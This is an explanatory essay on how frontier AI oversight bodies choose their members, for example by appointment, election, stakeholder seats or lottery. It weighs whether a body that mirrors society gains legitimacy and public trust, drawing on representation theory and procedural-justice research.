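# Whether AI governance bodies should mirror society, and what mirroring does for legitimacy and trust

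## Who oversees frontier AI, and how members are chosen

An AI oversight body is a group with a formal role in setting limits on AI developers, checking them, or advising those who do. Some of these groups are part of a company, some belong to a state, and a few are international. For example, a committee might have to decide whether a laboratory may train a new system and, a year later, whether it may release that system after tests show it can find security holes in other people's software. Someone must choose the committee's members before it can make either decision.

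An authority can appoint the members of an AI governance body, usually for what they know. Voters or shareholders can elect them. Organisations with a stake in the matter, such as companies, unions and charities, can each send somebody to fill a stakeholder seat. Or organisers can hold a lottery among the public, adjusted so that the members match the population's proportions on stated characteristics such as age, sex and education. A body whose members match the population in this way is called a mirrored body. Advocates of mirrored bodies tend to claim both that such a body has a better right to decide on the public's behalf and that the public will trust it more. Either claim can be true without the other, since people may distrust a body that has the right to decide or accept one that doesn't.

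Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the work of training and releasing them. A general-purpose system can write, program, interpret images and operate other software, while a narrower one might only read X-rays. Few companies can afford to build frontier systems, and their decisions affect people who are neither their customers nor their shareholders. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives this as a reason for its unusual governance. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company argued that customers and suppliers can bargain with an AI developer over the harms it imposes on them, while the general public has no contract with the developer and so has no bargaining power.

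### Boards, trusts and ethics boards

Stockholders elect the directors of an ordinary company and can remove them. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust can also elect and remove directors, because it holds a special class of share. Its five trustees own no stock in the company. In October 2026 the Trust elected four of the board's seven directors, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong (loops, 2026).

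Anthropic's board picked the first trustees after a year-long search. They had backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Trustees serve one-year terms, and the sitting trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company. Anthropic explained this process when Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, joined. The company's stated criterion is expertise. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, listed the other members in October 2026 as the head of a global health organisation, the head of a security think tank, and Stubbs. The fifth seat was empty because its holder, a former California Supreme Court justice, had left in August to become an Anthropic executive.

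Nothing Anthropic has published about the Trust calls for balance by sex, nationality or social background, let alone a match with any population. The trust agreement could contain such a clause, but loops notes that the agreement is not public.

How much the Trust's make-up matters depends on its powers, which changed as Anthropic prepared to list its shares in November 2026. The seven founders now hold 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, told The Irish Times that a board committee the founders control can also help to overrule one of the Trust's four board appointments (*After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?*, 2026). Fried thought the changes had "watered down" the Trust's authority without fundamentally altering how the company runs.

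Companies can also set up ethics boards, whose decisions are usually advisory but sometimes binding. The company normally chooses the members. *How to design an AI ethics board*, by Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, treats the choice of members as one of five design decisions, along with the board's responsibilities, legal structure, decision-making process and resources. The best-known similar body is Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews content decisions on Facebook and Instagram. In *Toward Representative AI Governance*, Rose (2026), who used to work at Meta, called it proof that independent bodies led by experts can settle questions that companies struggle to settle alone. The example applies only partly to frontier AI, because judging posts differs from judging whether a model is safe to release.

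### Government institutes, evaluators and auditors

The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test advanced models for their governments. Both are part of government departments and hire staff as departments do, so any democratic authority they have comes from the elected leaders above them.

The US government widened its role in June 2026, when President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. The order asks developers for a month of access to advanced models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). In September the White House had still not published the voluntary framework for these reviews. A coalition letter from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) urged the president to publish it. Without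 the framework, outsiders could not check who would review a system or against what standard.

Outside evaluators and auditors work under contract or by agreement with the developer. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised independent evaluators continuing, employee-like access to the company's systems, and Sam Altman of OpenAI made the same pledge within hours. In the essay *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, objected that the laboratories both engage these evaluators and define the risk thresholds they apply. Rival companies and governments have little reason to find this arrangement reassuring.

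The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September, leaves the same choice with the companies. The accord is voluntary, and the six companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It has four layers: technical controls, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives the internal and external reports and must ensure that the company fixes any problems.

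The accord's clauses that appear in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) set only one condition on the auditor and the committee, which is independence. They do not define independence or require expertise or balance. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord also does not create a common auditor appointed by the government or set a single testing method. In practice, each company can therefore pick its own auditor, and its board can pick the committee. Desai's opinion piece in Fortune, *Schellman CEO* (2026), runs under the headline question "Who audits the AI auditors?" Her firm sells AI audits, so she has a commercial interest in the answer, but the question is a fair one about the accord.

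### The UN and EU scientific panels

Two international panels have much fuller rules. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence writes a yearly report on the opportunities and risks of AI outside the military domain. The UN General Assembly's August resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), sets out its rules. The EU's scientific panel supports enforcement of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) contains the panel's rules, and the Commission's call for applicants, *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel*, also required a doctorate or equivalent experience.

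| | UN panel | EU panel |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 40 | At most 60 |
| Term | Three years | Two years, renewable |
| Who chooses | Open call; the Secretary-General recommends a list; the General Assembly appoints | Open call; the Commission appoints |
| Expertise | "Outstanding expertise" in AI and related fields, with an interdisciplinary perspective | Up-to-date scientific, technical or sociotechnical expertise; doctorate or equivalent |
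| Geography | Balance across regions and levels of development; no more than two members of one nationality | One to three nationals of each participating state, if qualified people apply; four-fifths of members from those states |
| Gender | Balance | Balance "to the extent possible"; preference for the under-represented gender between equally qualified candidates |
| Independence | Full disclosure of conflicts of interest; no more than two members from one institution; no UN employees | No job or contract with an AI provider that could affect independence; public declarations of interest |

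The participating states in the EU column are the EU's 27 members plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway.

The General Assembly appointed 40 people to the UN panel from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. They came from universities, companies, civil society, governments and international organisations, as Minkara noted for the UN Information Center in Washington. The European Commission appointed the EU panel on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. Neither panel can block a release. The General Assembly wanted the UN panel's reports to be "non-prescriptive". The most the EU panel can do is send the Commission's AI Office a qualified alert, which is a formal warning about a systemic risk.

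The rules on gender move the panels toward mirroring society, since a balanced panel and a mirrored one would both be about half women. The rules on geography give countries a presence but cannot give people equal weight. India has nearly 18 percent of the world's people, so a panel of 40 that mirrored the world would have about seven Indian members, but the UN's cap is two. Germany has about 18 percent of the people in the states that take part in the EU panel, which would come to eleven of the 60 seats, but the cap is three. Malta's proportional share would be less than a tenth of a seat, yet the Commission must appoint a Maltese expert if a suitable one applies. The requirement for a doctorate or its equivalent also excludes most of the public, whatever their nationality.

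In the preamble to its regulation, the Commission linked public trust in the panel's work to declarations of interest, a commitment to the public interest and open procedures, with a public list of members. It did not cite members' resemblance to the public as a source of trust.

The AI Act also has an Advisory Forum, which is closer to the stakeholder-seat model. According to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, its members come from academia, civil society and industry, including small firms, and the selection aims for gender and geographic balance.

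The two panels, the Trust and the accord have no published rule that members should mirror the population. Four cases are a small sample, and another body may well have such a rule. But these four are prominent, and where their founders wrote membership criteria, they wanted people who know the subject or are independent of the developers, and sometimes also a balance of countries and sexes.

### Choosing members by lottery

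Sortition is the choice of members by lottery, as in trial juries. A plain lottery among volunteers tends to produce an unrepresentative panel, because people who agree to spend several weekends discussing public policy differ from those who decline. Organisers therefore use stratified selection, a lottery with quotas that make the panel match the population on chosen characteristics. If half the adults in a country are women and 30 percent have a degree, a panel of 40 needs 20 women and 12 graduates, and the organisers draw lots only among combinations of volunteers that meet both targets. Meeting many quotas at once while keeping each volunteer's chances fair requires mathematical methods.

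A citizen panel is a group of lay people, chosen in this way, who hear evidence, deliberate, and then recommend or decide something. Larger panels are called citizens' assemblies, and scholars call panels of any size mini-publics. Members need no prior knowledge of the subject. They learn from expert witnesses, much as jurors do, and the experts do not vote.

Some public bodies and civic groups have begun to apply the idea to AI. Rose points to two in the United States, the Snohomish Civic Assembly on AI and the Utah Common Ground Panels on AI. He also mentions company projects such as Collective Constitutional AI, in which Anthropic asked members of the public what principles a model should follow. These efforts gather advice, but Rose would like a "People's Constitutional AI Council" that could move from public input toward public oversight, because no such body yet oversees a frontier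 developer.

### Why composition became a live question in 2026

An appointed body gets its standing from whoever appoints it. As long as people broadly trust their government, or at least the company concerned, they may not care much who picks the members. Rose argues that in the United States confidence in the federal government and in technology executives has collapsed at the same time, while surveys find that a large majority want regulation soon. If that is right, neither of the usual appointers can give a body much standing. In *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance*, Frazier (2026) introduced an interview with Tang by arguing that demand for regulation has surged, but that it remains open who should regulate, and that polls can only partly settle that question.

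In September, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI publicly agreed that the pace of AI development needed managing, and more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on Washington to back an international slowdown. This raised the question of who should set the pace. Landemore and Tang proposed a citizens' assembly drawn from the whole of humanity and independent of laboratories and national governments. A campaign called the Citizens' Track on AI, whose supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, wants to make community assemblies and global citizen deliberation central to international AI governance. In July it published recommendations for the next Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the UN meeting at which the scientific panel presents its yearly report.

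People who distrust companies and governments do not necessarily want a body that mirrors society. Rose cites a survey in which Americans trusted independent experts more than either industry or the federal government to set guardrails for AI. Someone with that view might be content with a panel like the EU's, provided its members were independent. Rose's scheme leaves technical work to experts and has the public define values and priorities. The choice between a panel of experts and a panel of citizens therefore depends partly on what the body has to decide and partly on what resembling the public would add to knowledge and independence.

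## What it means for a body to mirror society

People call a committee representative when its members resemble the public, but they also call a member of parliament a representative even if she resembles hardly anyone in her district. The political theorist Hanna Pitkin separated these uses in *The Concept of Representation* (1967), where most later discussion starts. She defined representing as making present again. Looking back on the book, she wrote that this core idea, of someone absent being in some way present, is too broad to distinguish the word's many particular senses.

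### Pitkin's four senses of representation

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* sets out the four senses that Pitkin distinguished.

Formalistic representation concerns the rules around a representative's position and has two parts. Authorisation is the process that gives the representative the position, such as an election or an appointment. Accountability is the ability of the people represented to punish the representative or get an explanation for the representative's actions. A representative can meet both conditions and still do the job badly.

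Descriptive representation means resembling the people represented, and it is judged by how accurate the resemblance is. Symbolic representation is what a representative means to people, and it is judged by whether they accept the representative as standing for them. A king can symbolically represent a nation without resembling or consulting his subjects. Substantive representation means acting in people's interests, and it is judged by whether the policies the representative advances serve those interests.

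Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust shows that a body can represent the public in some of the four senses but not others. Its purpose is partly to protect the general public, which is substantive representation, but the public did not authorise the trustees, and they don't have to resemble it. A survey would be needed to find out whether the public sees the Trust as standing for it.

Pitkin never explained how the four senses fit together, and she thought some of them conflict. For example, she held that descriptive representation leaves no room for accountability. Celis and Childs (2023) would rather drop the division, at least for the representation of women, and design formal procedures that have to accommodate women in all their variety. The division is still useful for AI oversight because a company or a government can provide one kind of representation without the others.

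### A matching body and a matching member

Descriptive representation includes both a body that mirrors society and a parliament that reserves a few seats for a minority. Mansbridge (1999), in *Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?*, calls the first form microcosmic and the second selective. In the microcosmic form, the whole assembly is a representative sample of the electorate. John Adams liked this idea in the eighteenth century, and so did the Anti-Federalists, who opposed the US Constitution. Only a lottery or another representative selection method can achieve it. In the selective form, an institution gives particular groups more members than the ordinary process would, to bring their numbers closer to their share of the population. For example, a party may set aside places for women, or a legislature may redraw electoral districts so that a minority can win some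 of them.

In the microcosmic form, the body as a whole resembles the public. A 60-year-old nurse on a citizen panel of 40 can speak for herself and doesn't have to speak for nurses or for people of 60, because the resemblance comes from the panel's overall mix of members. A woman in a seat reserved for women holds it because she is a woman, so people may well expect her to speak for women. The nurse may face the same kind of expectation anyway. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wendy Salkin has argued that an audience can turn someone into a group's informal representative merely by treating her words as the group's, even if she doesn't know about it or want it.

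The two forms also have different drawbacks. A random sample of the public would probably be less skilled at lawmaking than people who chose a political career and won elections. Mansbridge, who had studied New England town meetings, thought such a sample would make a plausible though far from ideal assembly, but she did not want it to replace a national legislature. Selective representation loses little talent, as long as the reasons for a group's low numbers are unrelated to its members' ability to do the job. Its main drawback is what she called essentialism, the assumption that all members of a group share some identity that nobody outside it can have.

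Mansbridge's proviso about ability helps distinguish between the membership rules of the EU's scientific panel. The preference for the under-represented gender is a selective measure that doesn't lower the panel's qualifications, because it only breaks ties between equally qualified candidates. The requirement for a doctorate or its equivalent reduces the number of members from some groups, but the Commission set it because it considers such training necessary for the work. Anyone objecting to that requirement on her grounds would have to show that the work doesn't need it.

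### Four aims

People who ask for a more representative oversight body may want any of four things:

- **Proportional match:** each group has the same share of seats as it has of the population.
- **Guaranteed presence:** each relevant group has at least one member, however small the group is.
- **Extra seats for the most affected:** groups with more at stake have more than their share.
- **Diversity of viewpoints:** the members hold a wide range of the views that bear on the decision, whoever they are.

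Suppose that one percent of a country's adults work in call centres, that AI may replace many of them, and that organisers are filling a panel of 40. A proportional match would give call-centre workers 0.4 of a seat, which rounds to none. A purely random draw of 40 adults would have about a 67 percent chance (0.99^40) of including no call-centre workers. Guaranteed presence would give them one seat. Organisers who wanted extra seats for the most affected might give them four, ten times their share, leaving everyone else with 36 seats instead of 39 or 40. Organisers who wanted diversity of viewpoints would reserve no seats for call-centre workers but would look for people who disagree about automation, some of whom might work in call centres.

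Which aim makes sense depends partly on what the body does. Mansbridge separates two functions of a democratic assembly. When members vote on a matter where interests conflict, each interest should carry weight in proportion to the number of people who have it. When members are trying to understand a problem, they need every perspective that could teach them something, and in theory one person is enough to supply each perspective. So proportion matters more for a committee that votes on whether a company may release a model than for a panel that only writes a report, such as the UN's.

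Mansbridge thought that in practice one member is seldom enough, even for discussion. Several people from a disadvantaged group can work out new ideas together and are more willing to voice an unpopular position. They can also sit on different subcommittees, and their disagreements show the other members that the group does not hold a single view. She concluded that each group will usually want as many members as its numbers justify. She did not argue for more than that, since her selective form raises a group towards its share of the population but not beyond it.

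The case for extra seats therefore needs a different principle, which is that people who bear more of the consequences should have more say. Stakeholder seats rest on a similar idea. This principle departs from one person, one vote, and it requires someone to decide who bears the most, which for AI depends on forecasts that experts dispute.

Guaranteed presence has a long history in campaigns for women's representation. Phillips (2012), in *Representation and inclusion*, recalled that the Beijing Declaration of 1995 called for women's full participation in decision-making, when many activists had come to think that an equal right to vote was not enough. Suzanne Dovi's typology, as reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, divides presence into attendance, voice and voting, and a group may have only the first. This happens when its single member attends every meeting but never speaks,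 or when she may not vote and nobody listens to her.

Diversity of viewpoints differs most from the other aims because it doesn't require counting people. John Dryzek and Simon Niemeyer have suggested that international organisations are better understood as representing discourses, meaning sets of shared concepts, assumptions and judgements. Such organisations affect too many people to include them all. For example, AI is described as a race between nations in one discourse and as a danger they all share in another. A body built on this idea would need someone to argue each case well, even if one had twenty times as many adherents. Mansbridge thinks selection should to some degree work against useless or harmful views. That gives someone the power to decide which views those are, a power that the organisers of a plain lottery don't have.

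### What the members share with the public

"Descriptive" suggests visible characteristics such as sex or skin colour. Mansbridge pointed out that it also covers shared experience, so a legislator who used to farm is to that degree a descriptive representative of farmers. Organisers of a mirrored body could try to match the public on demographics, life experience, opinions, or what people stand to gain or lose.

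Demographics are the easiest to check because people generally know their age and where they live, and a census gives the population's figures. But demographics may have little to do with the decision. In 1981 James Morone and Theodore Marmor criticised a US law that required citizen members of health planning boards to reflect the social, economic, linguistic and racial make-up of their areas. They wrote that representing left-handers or redheads would defy common sense, and they thought the idea of mirroring gave designers little basis for deciding which traits to leave out.

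Mansbridge argued that the characteristics a body should mirror depend on the decision it is making. Left-handers should have a voice when a body discusses the design of surgical instruments, because they know something about the subject that right-handers don't. They should have weight in a vote when their interests conflict with other people's. On most questions, neither condition holds. If an AI oversight body were setting rules for medical chatbots, age and chronic illness would probably matter. The relevant characteristics are harder to identify when the body is deciding whether to release a system that can find security holes, because nearly everyone depends on software.

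Matching on opinion looks more direct than matching on personal characteristics. Phillips, in *From a Politics of Ideas to a Politics of Presence?*, described it as the conventional view in liberal democracies, where people treat difference as mainly a matter of ideas and judge representation by how well it reflects voters' opinions, preferences and beliefs. On this view, representatives' personal characteristics matter little. But opinion is hard to match when the subject is new. A survey can record whether someone wants more regulation of AI, but not her opinion on a choice that nobody has yet put to her.

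The philosopher Iris Marion Young distinguished the opinions that representatives can bring from their interests and perspectives. Interests, in her terms, are what determine people's prospects in life, such as their material resources. Perspectives show up in the kinds of question people think to ask. A call-centre worker and a software engineer might both tell a pollster that AI needs stricter rules. A body chosen only to match the public's opinions would treat them as interchangeable, even though only the worker stands to lose a job and the two would probably ask an expert witness different questions.

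Young also warned that a member chosen for one characteristic can neglect people who share it but differ in other ways. Her example was a Latino representative who speaks for straight Latinos at the expense of gay and lesbian ones. Organisers can add a quota for sexuality, but a panel of 40 has too few seats to reflect every difference in a society.

### Which population to mirror

A body can mirror a population only if someone has defined that population. For frontier AI, there are at least four candidates: a nation, the users of a product, everyone a decision affects, and all of humanity.

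A nation is the most practical population to mirror. It has a census and usually a government that could give the body legal powers. A product's users are a convenient choice for a company, which can reach them through their accounts. But users already have some influence over the developer because they can switch to another product. A panel of users would leave out people without that influence, including anyone who loses work to a product they have never used.

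Mirroring everyone affected by a decision sounds fairest but is the hardest to carry out. Nobody has a list of the people a model release will affect, and who belongs on it would depend on what the body decides. If the body allowed the release and criminals used the model to attack hospitals, the people affected would include patients who had never heard of the model. The affected group may be mostly local when the question is where to build a data centre, but close to all of humanity when it is whether to release a frontier system.

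Advocates of a global body start from that last possibility. In *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, Patel and Wilson (2025) argued that power over AI is global, while most meaningful regulation so far has been national and has dealt with harms after they occurred. Both were then helping to set up a permanent Global Citizens' Assembly, so they were arguing for their own project. The assembly's first subject was climate, and they planned for it to start deliberating on AI in early 2026.

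Global participation can take forms that do not mirror humanity. Davies, in *OpenGovHub discussion*, listed five models for citizen deliberation on AI. One was an international assembly with a core of members chosen by lottery, surrounded by self-organised community assemblies. The others included regional panels that feed into scientific reports or summits, local dialogues under a common framework, and digital platforms open to people who choose to take part. An open platform could gather many views, but its participants would match the world's population only by chance.

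A 100-seat body that mirrored the world's population would have 18 members from India, 17 from China and 4 from the United States, based on Worldometer's 2026 population shares of 17.79, 17.02 and 4.20 percent. Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil would have 3 each. JIRCAS's *The Changing Global Population Landscape* (2026), which draws on United Nations figures, puts the three largest countries at 1.48 billion, 1.41 billion and 350 million people out of about 8.3 billion, which gives them the same number of seats.

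In a global assembly of 100, each seat stands for about 83 million people, which is almost exactly the population of Germany and more than most countries have. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* covers 237 countries and areas, so at least 137 of them would have no member. Organisers would have to group small countries into regions or leave those seats to chance. A plain lottery could leave out even a large country. About one draw in 70 would produce an assembly without a single American.

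Countries' shares of the world population will also change. JIRCAS reports projections that in 2100 China will have about 630 million people and Nigeria about 480 million, out of 10.2 billion worldwide. China would then go from 17 seats to 6, and Nigeria from 3 to 5. If today's decisions affect people alive at the end of the century, a body that matches the present population gives some countries too much weight and others too little.

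These numbers matter because frontier AI comes mainly from the United States and China. Patel and Wilson name OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Baidu and Tencent as examples of the organisations that shape it. The two countries would have 21 seats in the 100-seat assembly, and even voting together those members would need another 30 votes for a majority. The other 79 members would come from countries that mostly use what American and Chinese companies build. Supporters may see this as the point of the assembly, since those countries live with the results and have little control over them. But the assembly could not make an American or Chinese company obey it without the consent of the company or its government, and both governments would know that their citizens could be outvoted by almost four to one.

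A citizen panel that perfectly matched the United States would leave out almost 96 percent of humanity. If China also had a perfect panel, the two together would still leave out 79 percent. An American panel could reasonably be said to resemble the people whose government has authority over OpenAI and Anthropic, but it would not resemble the people those companies' products reach.

### Four hard cases

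The table applies the four aims to panels that each look representative in some respect.

| Panel | Proportional match | Guaranteed presence | Extra seats for the most affected | Diversity of viewpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches on age, sex and region; all members hold one view of AI | Yes, on those three characteristics | Yes, for those groups only | No | No |
| Matches on opinion; all members are graduates | On opinion only | No, non-graduates are absent | No | Yes, for the opinions measured |
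| 40 experts, balanced by sex and region | Roughly, on sex | Yes, for sexes and regions | No | Possibly, among experts |
| Perfect match, hand-picked by the company it oversees | Yes | Yes, for groups large enough to earn a seat | No | Yes on paper |

The panel with one view of AI would be a faithful mirror only if the whole country shared that view. Suppose 80 percent of a country wants a halt to frontier development. If organisers drew 40 people at random, all 40 would want a halt only about once in 7,500 draws. A unanimous panel suggests that the selection process favoured one side, perhaps because the invitation appealed mainly to people who were already worried. Quotas for age, sex and region would not have revealed this. Mansbridge uses William Gray and George Crockett, two Black members of the US Congress, to show how much people who share a characteristic can differ. Gray, who chaired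 the House Budget Committee, did not support the Black Caucus's alternative budget, while Crockett condemned the State Department for refusing a visa to the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat. She argued that a Congress with both men in it represented African Americans more richly than one with either man alone.

The panel of graduates would do well if it only had to vote at once on the question that the organisers had used to match it. It would do worse in a long discussion, where new questions come up and members draw on their own experience. Nobody on the panel could say from experience what it is like to look for work without a degree. Mansbridge (2015) discusses the same problem for social class in *Should Workers Represent Workers?*. She accepts that attention to legislators' backgrounds can distract citizens from whether those legislators are able and willing to make good policy, but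 thinks this drawback is worth accepting in some historical circumstances.

The panel of 40 experts resembles the UN's scientific panel, whose rules make it nearly proportional by sex but not by geography. The members also come from a small and highly educated part of every region, so a Nigerian professor of computer science may have more in common with a Canadian one than with most Nigerians. Suzanne Dovi raised the general problem in *Preferable descriptive representatives*, objecting that the case for representing disadvantaged groups through their own members came without criteria for choosing which members. The panel can still be fit to write a scientific report, but its regional balance cannot show what people in those regions want.

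A company can hand-pick a panel that matches the public on every listed characteristic but is unusually deferential to the company. Suppose one seat calls for a woman in her thirties from the north of the country without a degree, and 200 candidates fit. The company can interview all of them and choose the one least likely to make trouble. If it does this for every seat, the panel will still match the public on age, sex, region, education and even stated opinions about AI. Organisers could add deference to the list of characteristics to match, but the company could then select on some other trait that isn't listed.

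In Pitkin's terms, this panel has descriptive representation, but its authorisation comes from the company. If the company can dismiss members, they are also accountable to it. Companies are in a similar position with their auditors under the White House accord. A lottery run by an outside organisation with the same quotas could produce a panel with an identical profile on paper, but the company would have no say in which of the 200 women got the seat.

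## What legitimacy and trust mean, and how they are measured

Suppose an AI company hand-picks a panel and publishes the panel's profile, but not how it chose the members. If an independent lottery drew another panel with the same profile, the public would probably rate the two similarly in a poll, even though the company controls the first.

Polls measure perceived legitimacy, which is people's belief that a body has the right to decide. A body has normative legitimacy if it actually has that right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), the sociologist Max Weber used "legitimacy" only for the belief. He thought people might hold it because an order is old, they have faith in its leaders, or they trust its legality. Psychologists have mostly followed him. In *Psychological perspectives on legitimacy and legitimation*, Tyler (2006) defined legitimacy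 as a psychological property that leads people to see an authority as proper and just, and so to feel that they ought to defer to it.

Philosophers more often use "legitimacy" to mean the right to rule itself. John Rawls asked when a state's use of force is justified. Joseph Raz asked what separates an authority that has the right to rule from one that only claims it and gets people to obey. He answered that an authority is normally justified if people follow the reasons that already apply to them better by obeying its directives than by relying on their own judgement. By this test, an AI oversight body could have authority over a hospital manager, whatever she thought of it, if its rulings kept dangerous software out of her wards more reliably than she could.

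A national AI regulator could have legal powers from parliament, its own budget, no ties to developers and a good record of catching dangerous models. Even so, only 20 percent of the public might trust it if a newspaper wrongly reported that developers had bribed it. On Raz's account, the regulator would keep its right to decide despite this low trust. The distrust would still be a practical problem, because people who think the regulator is corrupt may ignore its warnings.

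Some theorists think this division is too sharp. David Beetham argued against Weber that power is legitimate when it can be justified in terms of people's beliefs, which is different from people believing that it is legitimate. The hand-picked panel would fail Beetham's test in a country where people think companies shouldn't choose their own overseers and approve of the panel only because they don't know who chose it.

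### Participation, process and results

Political scientists who study the European Union widely use Fritz Scharpf's division of the grounds for legitimacy into input, meaning participation by the people, and output, meaning policies that work for the people. Schmidt, in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (2013), added the process between the two, which she called throughput. She judged it by whether it is effective, accountable, transparent, inclusive and open to consultation.

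A body's composition could affect all of these. On the input side, members bring in the concerns of people like themselves. However, Scharpf had elections in mind, and a lottery gives no say to the millions of people it doesn't select. During the process, composition affects who questions the witnesses and whether one side dominates. It could also affect the results, because members with varied experience may notice harms that others miss, while members without technical knowledge may misread a safety test.

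Scholars often assume that input and output can compensate for each other, so that good results excuse low participation or the reverse. Schmidt and Wood (2019), in *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy*, argued that a good process can't compensate for a lack of either, although a bad one can discredit both. If they are right, mirroring society might excuse some of a panel's mediocre decisions if it counts as public participation, but not if it counts as part of a good process. If a company had rigged the selection, mirroring would be unlikely to preserve the panel's legitimacy once the public found out.

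### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is a person's reliance on a body, and trustworthiness is the competence, honesty and reliability that would justify it. The philosopher Onora O'Neill has complained that public debate focuses on trust and gives too little attention to trustworthiness. In *What makes a Good Auditor?* (2009), she cited a 2007 poll in which 90 percent of British respondents said they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth and 18 percent said the same of journalists. Such figures record attitudes to a whole profession. They don't show whether a particular doctor is good, and they aren't evidence that doctors in general deserve the trust.

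O'Neill gives examples of both misplaced trust and misplaced distrust. Investors entrusted billions to the fraudster Bernard Madoff, and some parents refused the MMR vaccine because they wrongly thought it more dangerous than measles. Raising trust in general would have protected some children but ruined more investors. O'Neill therefore rejected more trust as a goal in the talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, and wanted people to trust the trustworthy and no one else.

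The same harm could occur with AI. If a mirrored panel made people more confident in a company's safety checks without improving those checks, people would rely too much on the company's models and might stop asking for stronger oversight.

O'Neill thinks systems of accountability should give institutions a reason to behave well and outsiders evidence they can understand. She noted that public trust had fallen over the same decades in which accountability grew stricter, and suspected that incomprehensible reports were part of the reason. By contrast, anyone can understand a panel's mix of ages and sexes, which may help the panel win trust, but that mix is weak evidence of whether its members are honest or competent.

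### Fair treatment and winning

Tyler is best known for research on why people accept decisions that go against them. Much of it concerns the courts and the police. Tyler, Goff and MacCoun (2015) explain in *The Impact of Psychological Science on Policing in the United States* that, in his theory of procedural justice, people care about having a voice, neutral decision-making, respectful treatment, and whether the authority means well. People who think an authority has treated them fairly are more likely to see it as legitimate, and those who see it as legitimate are more likely to comply.

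Some of the evidence comes from people with a stake in the outcome. *Voice, Control, and Belonging* (MacCoun, 2005) describes a New Jersey programme that sent car-accident claims worth up to $15,000 to non-binding arbitration. Officials hoped to relieve the courts, but the share of cases settled privately fell from 92 to 45 percent because litigants took the opportunity to have a hearing. In surveys, they rated telling their side of the story as more important than winning or saving money.

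MacCoun also reported a study of civil litigants in US federal courts in nine states. Their decision to accept an arbitrator's award was more strongly associated with how fair they thought the procedure was (a standardised coefficient of 0.47) than with the size of the award (0.20). This is evidence about behaviour, since litigants who refused the award could go to trial. It doesn't fully establish causation, because litigants who were already inclined to accept may have judged the hearing fairer in hindsight.

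In *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance*, Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues (2019) argued that researchers had overstated what governments can gain from better procedures. They distinguished a procedure from people's opinion of it. A fairer procedure affects acceptance only if people notice that it is fairer and give weight to that fairness. Suppose people rate a referendum 0.2 points fairer than a decision by experts, on a scale from 0 to 1, and a full point of fairness raises acceptance by 0.5. The referendum then raises acceptance by only 0.1 (0.2 × 0.5). Winning affects acceptance directly, and also indirectly because winners consider the procedure fairer.

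The team ran 27 experiments in Sweden. In 18 of them, people read about an imaginary decision, such as a ban on religious symbols in schools. In the other nine, school classes received real money, about $290 on average, and decided whether to give it to Doctors Without Borders or spend it on a celebration. The team randomly varied how each class reached its decision.

Getting the preferred outcome affected people's acceptance of a decision about twice as much as the procedure did. This was true even when the researchers compared a direct vote with a decision by experts or representatives, which they thought was probably the most effective procedural change a government could make. Whether experts or elected representatives decided rarely made a difference. In 25 of the 27 experiments, people also rated the procedure as fairer when they got what they wanted. Most participants were teenagers,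 but a further experiment on a local begging ban, with 1,001 Swedish adults, produced the same pattern.

These findings cast doubt on how far an authority can raise perceived fairness by changing its procedures. They don't refute Tyler's findings, since perceived fairness was strongly linked to acceptance in every experiment. The setting also differs, because a litigant gets her own hearing, while a policy applies to everyone at once and few people help make it. For the public, most decisions about frontier AI are policies in this sense. A developer asking permission to release a model is more like a litigant, so Tyler's evidence may be a better guide to how developers would react than to how the public would.

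Esaiasson and colleagues limited their claim to the acceptance of particular decisions, and allowed that fair procedures might still build trust in an authority over the long run. A person may accept a committee's ruling because she likes it, even if she has no confidence in the committee, or think a ruling is mistaken but keep her confidence because the committee has been careful for ten years. An oversight body needs this lasting confidence most when it has to announce something unwelcome, and a survey about one decision can't measure it. Researchers would have to survey the same people repeatedly over several years, including after decisions that went against them.

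### How survey experiments work

Researchers can test whether composition affects legitimacy with a vignette experiment. They write a short description of a decision, vary one detail, and randomly assign each respondent a version. Random assignment should make the groups alike on average in age, politics and everything else, so a difference between their average answers that is too large to be due to chance is an effect of the detail. Comparing real bodies is a poor test because a balanced committee may also be better funded or newer than an unbalanced one, and people may be reacting to that.

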